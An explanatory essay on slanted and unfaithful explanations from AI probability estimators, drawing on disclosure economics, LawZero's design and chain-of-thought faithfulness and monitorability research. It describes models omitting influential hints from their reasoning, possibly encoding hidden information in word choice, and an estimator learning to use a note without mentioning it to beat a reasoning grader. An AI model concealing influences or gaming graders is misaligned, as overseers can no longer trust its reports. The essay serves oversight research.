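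The order of the statements is easy to fix, because code can shuffle them or alternate between the two sides, but their wording is harder to fix. LawZero's plan to return a list of statements with probabilities leaves less room for tone than free prose does, but the wording of each statement can still slant the reader's judgement.

### Sceptical readers

A reader who suspects selection can allow for it, and in economic theory her suspicion can force the other side to disclose everything. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. He can't lie about the number, but he can be vague. If he announces "at least six", a careful buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have earned more by announcing seven. If he says nothing, she concludes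 that the box is empty. He can't gain by being vague, so he reveals the true number.

This argument holds only if the seller knows the number and buyers know that he knows it. Lying must be impossible, or buyers must be able to check his statement easily. Communication must take almost no time or effort, and buyers must follow the reasoning all the way through. Grossman points out that a doctor might have to give a patient years of medical training to explain his own contribution to the study of ulcers. The decisive reason for an estimate may be just as hard to explain.

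In such cases, Grossman's seller can offer a warranty instead. A buyer with a full guarantee against breakdown doesn't need to understand the engine. Similarly, an estimator's record of accurate forecasts might let readers trust its probabilities without understanding its reasoning, but it wouldn't show whether the reasons it gives are a fair selection.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied a salesman who has N pieces of data about his product and may conceal any of them but can't misreport them. If the buyer can tell when he is holding something back, he discloses everything relevant to her decision. But if she can take in only k of the N pieces, there is an equilibrium in which he reports the k most favourable ones and she assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest one he reported.

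This is close to the harbour example. Suppose the reader knows that the explanation will include three favourable facts whenever at least three exist, but not how many exist. If each fact either doubles or halves the odds, it is favourable with probability 2/3 if the harbour will reopen and 1/3 if it won't. With ten facts, the chance of at least three favourable ones is 0.997 if the harbour will reopen and 0.701 if it won't. Seeing three favourable facts should therefore move her only to odds of 1.42 to 1, or a probability of 0.59.

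Her correct belief depends on how many facts the estimator had to choose from.

| Relevant facts in total | Correct belief after seeing three favourable ones |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 0.50 |

A reader usually doesn't know how much evidence the estimator had to choose from. She may not suspect that the estimator was selective, since she came to it for a neutral account. And if she assumes an explanation is slanted when it is a fair sample, she discards good evidence.

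A reader's scepticism also forces disclosure only from someone who gains by being believed. Grossman's seller reveals that his box holds six apples because he wants a better price than he would get for an empty one. An estimator with no stake in what its reader believes has no such incentive. If it slants its explanations out of habit, the reader's doubts may keep her from being overconfident, but they won't make the next explanation more complete.

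One advantage an estimator has over a salesman is that the reader can ask it what else it considered. The system could also print a tally with every explanation, such as "ten relevant facts, five on each side". In this example, the tally alone would bring the reader's estimate back to 0.5. The tally would need to weight the facts when they differ in strength, and somebody would have to check that it was accurate.

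### Persuading a fully rational judge

Knowing exactly how the selection works doesn't fully protect a reader. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both start with a probability of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if that probability reaches 0.5. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to call, but must by law report the full result.

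The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three sevenths of the innocent ones. Of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows this, so when the result points to guilt, she correctly believes that the probability of guilt is 30/60, or 0.5. She is then indifferent between the two verdicts, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts.

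The prosecutor therefore gets convictions in 60 per cent of cases, although both the prosecutor and the judge know that only 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. A fully informative investigation would have led to convictions in 30 per cent. The judge reaches the right verdict in 70 per cent of cases, the same as if she had ignored the investigation and acquitted everyone.

Nobody deceived the judge, and her beliefs are perfectly calibrated. A developer who checked only whether readers' probabilities matched the outcomes would find no problem. The displayed-statements test wouldn't reveal one either, because the report contains everything the prosecutor learned. The prosecutor introduced the slant earlier, when he decided what to investigate. An estimator that searches for its own evidence could have the same problem if something other than accuracy guided the search.

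The result depends on the prosecutor committing to an investigation before he knows how it will turn out. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) explains that if he could say whatever he liked afterwards, the judge would ignore him and acquit everyone. Software makes this kind of commitment easy, since a display rule written into the code applies to every question. Publishing the rule doesn't make it harmless, because the prosecutor's strategy works even though the judge knows his rule.

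### Slant without a reader-based reward

Salesmen and prosecutors want something from their audience, which gives them an incentive to slant what they say. Training that never rewards an estimator for readers' reactions doesn't create this incentive, but the estimator's explanations can still be slanted for other reasons.

An Explainer that learns from persuasive text might propose the facts advocates usually mention, even if the estimator then evaluates each one correctly. Labelling claims as claims doesn't recover facts nobody wrote down. If the harbour's press office published the five favourable facts and nobody published the others, a good estimator should allow for the possibility that the facts were selected, as Grossman's buyer does, but it can't identify the missing ones. Bengio and colleagues assume that the prior and the dataset are neutral, and they treat deliberate engineering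 of either as a separate problem.

The slant can also come from the starting model. *Machine Bullshit* found that approval training can make models mislead with true statements more often, and predictive-consistency scoring may not remove that tendency.

The convention of giving reasons for one's answer can also slant an explanation. Suppose six of the ten facts favour reopening and four count against it, so the odds are 4 to 1 and the estimator reports 0.8. An explanation that lists only the six supporting facts takes a literal reader to 64 to 1, or 0.98, whereas one that lists three facts for and one against would leave her at 0.8. When the estimate is 0.2, the same convention takes her to 0.02. She becomes overconfident in both directions, even though nobody has tried to persuade her.

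The system may also average over dozens of sets of latent statements but have room to display only one. A rule meant to pick the clearest or most helpful set could easily end up picking the most convincing one. Finally, a developer choosing between two equally accurate versions of the system may keep the one whose explanations users prefer.

### Fixing the display rule in advance

Under LawZero's Requirement 5.19, explicit, audited criteria must govern all choices that the Scaffold makes outside the estimator, including "any choice among internally coherent candidate outputs". The requirement doesn't mention explanations, but picking one coherent trace out of many to show a reader is plainly such a choice.

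The requirement would stop a developer from hiding a preference in the display rule, but it wouldn't guarantee a fair explanation. The rule "Show the three statements that most increase the estimate" is explicit, and an auditor could confirm that the code follows it. Most of the criteria that Bengio and colleagues give as examples wouldn't reject the rule either. The training objective and calibration concern probabilities, which don't depend on which facts are displayed, and predicted harm matters only if the slant would contribute to a harm that the designers specified. A fixed suite of tests, another of their examples, could catch the slant if it included the comparison of restricted and full estimates.

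Relying on auditors to spot slant afterwards is risky. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) examines explanations of what would have changed a model's decision, such as a higher income for a rejected borrower. Often many changes would have worked, so the explanation's provider can pick a convenient one. The paper finds that such cherry-picking can look the same as ordinary variation, even to an auditor with extensive access. Reproducing the stated procedure doesn't prove that the provider followed it at the time, or that the provider didn't consider and drop other explanations. The paper therefore argues for setting constraints before anyone generates an explanation.

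For an estimator, the developer could fix the display rule before the questions arrive and have the system log every candidate trace, including the ones it didn't show. A reasonable rule might show the strongest fact on each side in random order, together with the tally and both estimates. The clerk would see one reason to expect the harbour to reopen and one to doubt it, a note that eight more facts are evenly split between the two sides, and 0.5 for both the full and the restricted estimate.

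## Explanations whose words do not carry the actual reasoning

Even with a balanced display, the reasons on the clerk's screen may not be the ones that produced the number. This can happen in two ways.

The explanation may omit what drove the estimate. Suppose the estimator's context includes a note that yesterday's forecaster gave the harbour a 0.8 chance of reopening. The note raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.7, but the explanation mentions only the divers and the tide. This differs from a slanted explanation, which leaves out evidence about the harbour.

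Alternatively, the explanation may have hidden content, which is information that the model can get from the text but a person reading its ordinary meaning can't. The written statements then do affect the estimate, but partly through information the clerk can't see.

### Why a predictive score could reward hidden content

Suppose the estimator, when it answers directly, gives each of many harbour closures a 0.5 chance of ending on time. With more computation, the system could work out which closures have a 0.8 chance and which have a 0.2 chance. If the explanation carries this result to the final step, the expected Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.16. Because the score depends only on the prediction, the gain of 0.09 is the same whether the explanation states the result in a plain sentence or encodes it in the choice between equivalent phrases.

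An ideal estimator would gain nothing from hidden content, because an explanation written from the context x adds no evidence about the harbour. But a real network can do only limited computation at each step, and writing lets it carry intermediate results forward. Written reasoning helps because of this limit, and hidden content could help for the same reason.

The wording of an explanation can encode a probability separately from what the explanation says. Five statements, each with 16 equally apt wordings, can appear in 16⁵ = 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. The choice of wording could therefore carry up to 20 bits, while a probability rounded to a whole percentage needs fewer than 7. This upper limit doesn't show that any model uses the capacity. Training would have to produce a consistent way of choosing wordings and a matching way of reading them. If a fixed template allowed only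 one wording per statement, the choice of wording could carry no information.

A predictive score doesn't favour hidden content over plain statements either, if plain statements work equally well. Plain statements will probably be easier for a model that has learned from human text. This could change if training also rewarded brevity or penalised certain content.

### Why LawZero expects plain meanings

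In LawZero's design, a statement can't serve only as a message to the final step, because the estimator must also judge separately whether the statement is true. This limits what a statement can assert much more than how it is worded, since 16 equivalent wordings of a true statement should all get the same high probability.

The design also uses one language throughout, so "Divers have removed the barge" can be a latent statement or part of a record that the harbour office made that claim. Bengio and colleagues expect the network to learn one shared meaning for both uses, because that is the simplest way to account for reports, translations and measurements from many sources. If the estimator instead used the sentence to mean "the harbour office is optimistic", it might predict the office's announcements well, but it would do badly on sonar readings and the divers' own logs.

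Finally, they argue that a private meaning, like a coherent fiction, needs a longer description and must make up for the extra length through better predictions. If a private meaning takes 1,000 extra bits to specify and improves predictions by an average of 0.01 bits per record, it makes up for those bits after 100,000 records. The extra bits are counted only once, while the gain grows with the dataset, so this argument is much stronger against useless private meanings than against useful ones.

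These arguments work better against a private meaning that replaces the ordinary one than against one that is added to it. If a statement means what it appears to mean, but its wording also carries an extra meaning, the statement will still be consistent with every translation, measurement and report.

The separate evaluation is part of the design, but the rest is only expected. Assumption 4.11 of the paper is that, with enough data and computation, the estimator will have "semantic coverage": it won't confidently rule out the intended reading of a statement unless the data do, and it will treat any remaining ambiguity as uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues support the assumption partly by citing the language skills of existing models, but they acknowledge that these skills don't guarantee that a latent statement refers to what its words suggest. They want developers to test the assumption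 in any concrete system.

If serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes, as they argue, an isolated shift in meaning poses little danger to the Guardrail, though it could still mislead the clerk.

### Rewording the statements

Bengio and colleagues propose rewording questions to check the estimator's answers. A developer could test explanations in a similar way.

1. The estimator gives a probability using the original explanation.
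2. Another system, which doesn't know that probability, replaces each statement with an equivalent one.
3. The estimator answers again, with the same context and the same truth values for the statements.
4. The developer compares the two probabilities, and repeats the test with other rewordings and other questions.

If an explanation's ordinary meaning carried the information, rewording the explanation should hardly change the estimate. Suppose the estimator gives a closure a probability of 0.5 without an explanation and 0.8 with one. If the estimate falls back to 0.5 after rewording, rather than staying at 0.8, the explanation's contribution depended on its particular words.

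A change in one estimate after rewording proves little, because networks also react to harmless differences in phrasing. Scoring many questions helps to distinguish such reactions from a loss of information. In the example, the expected Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.1625 if rewording only moves each estimate by 0.05 in a random direction, but it returns to 0.25 if rewording destroys the information.

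Poor paraphrasing can also cause a large drop. For example, replacing "the divers finished on Friday" with "the divers finished recently" removes a useful fact. People should therefore check that the replacements are equivalent. The developer should also run the same test on explanations written by people, which are unlikely to contain hidden content, to see how much their score worsens.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) ran a version of this test on Claude models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They found no sign that the benefit of this reasoning came from information in its particular phrasing. This is reassuring, but the models they tested predate today's reasoning models, which developers train much more heavily on the results of their reasoning.

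An estimator that ignores its explanation will always pass the test, so the developer also needs to change the explanation's meaning and check that the estimate changes. In the earlier harbour example, changing "divers have removed the barge" to "divers have not removed the barge" should lower the conditional probability from 0.6 to 0.3. As *Lie to Me* (2026) recounts, Lanham and colleagues similarly cut reasoning short and inserted mistakes. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) notes that models could still reach the correct answer after such changes. The models may have ignored the text, or they may have noticed the mistake and corrected it without writing the correction down.

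An estimator that passes both tests may still have problems. Rewording an explanation doesn't change which statements it includes, so it won't remove information carried by that selection. If the estimator misunderstands an idea the same way under every phrasing, rewording won't change the estimate. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* also reports an objection by Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) that existing tests of this kind can be seen as measuring whether outputs are consistent rather than how the model works internally.

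The developer could also have a paraphraser randomly reword the statements during training, before the estimator gives its final probability. Only information that survives rewording could then improve the score. Like Bengio's 2024 translation test, this method doesn't require a reader's approval. However, the estimator would lose some fine distinctions that the paraphraser blurs. The developer would also need a different paraphraser for later tests, because training would have adapted the estimator to the first one.

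### Reasons the explanation leaves out

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if its steps match the process that produced the answer. They can't observe that process directly, so they usually change something that might influence the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If adding the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, they counted the hint as having influenced it and checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint. Averaged across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

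The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain these omissions. This is a problem for readers like those in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, who trusted answers more when the explanations were longer.

Chen and colleagues also trained a model with rewards for correct answers only. The share of cases in which it admitted using a hint rose at first, then levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on a harder set. Rewarding correct answers therefore improved faithfulness, but most of the omissions remained. They did not test a proper scoring rule, which might do better or worse.

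Written reasoning may be informative more often than these percentages suggest, because a model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains, citing earlier work, that when a task is hard enough, a model needs to write out its steps to solve it. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues (2025) likewise argued, in a post for the evaluation organisation METR, that reasoning may be highly informative even if it is "unfaithful" in such tests. But many influences on a probability are more like a simple hint. For example, a previous forecast can move the number without any intermediate steps.

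Models can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests for this with ordinary questions, including pairs that can't both have the same answer. For example, an estimator asked whether ship A will dock before ship B, and then whether B will dock before A, might answer 0.7 both times, citing A's faster engine the first time and B's shorter route the second. LawZero's consistency penalty should apply here, because the probabilities add up to more than 1. It wouldn't apply if the estimator answered 0.7 and 0.3 but gave reasons that had nothing to do with either number. The study found that models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely so.

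Work from 2026 suggests that a single faithfulness score for a model can be misleading. *Lie to Me* cites evidence that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. It also describes a study in which a model's internal reasoning seemed more faithful than its visible output. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the same kind of divergence between what open-weight models write while thinking and what they include in their answers. If this pattern holds for estimators, someone who sees only a polished explanation will learn less about what caused an estimate than someone who can read the estimator's reasoning.

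Many researchers now measure monitorability instead of faithfulness. OpenAI's *evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. Reasoning can look faithful and still be hard to monitor if it omits an important factor.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* has a language model grade two aspects of this. Legibility is how easily a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. These grades are easy to obtain, but high grades don't rule out either failure. The harbour explanation could give enough reasons to justify 0.7 without mentioning the forecaster's note. A text could also have hidden content even if its ordinary meaning is perfectly legible and complete.

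OpenAI found that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor, and that asking them follow-up questions helps further. An auditor may therefore want a long record of the reasoning even if a long explanation would make the clerk overconfident. The same work found no meaningful loss of monitorability from reinforcement learning at the scale then in use. OpenAI later reported that monitorability declined with GPT-6 Astra, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, and that it weakened further in some tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

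OpenAI has released datasets and code from its evaluations so that other developers can report the monitorability of their models too. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it checks monitorability during training and before deployment.

### Whether to reward readable reasoning

Training a model with a grader that scores its reasoning may not fix these omissions. The grader has access only to what the model wrote, so the training can improve the text without changing how the model reaches its answer.

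Suppose using the old forecaster's note improves the estimator's average score by 0.05, but a grader who considers such notes unreliable deducts 0.10 whenever the reasoning mentions one. The estimator then has three options.

| What the estimator does | Gain from prediction | Grader's deduction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the note and mentions it | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| Ignores the note | 0 | 0 | 0 |
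| Uses the note without mentioning it | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

The grader was meant to favor the second option, but the third scores highest. The estimator's reasoning also looks better than it did before training, so someone relying on the grader's scores would have reason to think the problem had gone away.

Leaving the reasoning unscored avoids this, but then nothing directly rewards the estimator for keeping it readable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls the ability to read a model's reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity". Changes in training rewards could end it, as could new architectures that reason in internal numbers instead of words. The paper recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability.

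Commercial pressure also affects how much of their reasoning models write out. Inc. Russia describes an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, which found that newer models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the intermediate steps. The study attributed this partly to greater ability, and also to architecture, training methods and efforts to save computation. A small model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, and is easier to monitor, but it needs more computation, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

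Some developers have decided that the risk from scoring the reasoning is worse. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, OpenAI's guidelines say that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. Such a grader can score the model's actions and answers, but it can't reward reasoning for looking good.

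In the example, hiding the reasoning removes the deduction of 0.10. The estimator then earns 0.05 for using the note whether or not it mentions the note, so it has no incentive to conceal or disclose it. Some indirect pressure may remain, because the same network writes the reasoning and the answer, and habits that training rewards in one could spread to the other.

The practice is easy to get wrong. OpenAI disclosed that some graders had accidentally scored the reasoning of recent models during reinforcement learning, but argued that this had not damaged monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. Such accidents therefore don't always do noticeable harm, but we can infer little from this case about the effects of sustained, deliberate scoring.

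LawZero couldn't adopt OpenAI's practice in full, because its training objective has to use the explanation's statements to score their probabilities. But the objective doesn't score the explanation's appearance, so it wouldn't penalize the estimator for mentioning the forecaster's note. The estimator might still give its final probability directly, without the note's influence passing through the statements.

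A developer could reward an explanation for disclosing what influenced an estimate, without rating how convincing it looks, by planting the influences herself. She could add a forecaster's note to some questions, measure how far the estimate moves when she removes it, and score the explanation on whether it reports that effect. An explanation that cited the note as an influence when removing it changed nothing would be penalized as much as one that concealed a real effect. This would reward accuracy about causes, but only for the influences she planted, and the estimator might not learn to disclose others.

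She could also leave the working unscored and use readers' ratings to train only a separate presenter, which turns the working into prose. But the clerk would then read a text that played no part in the estimate, so the system would need to log both texts for an auditor to compare.
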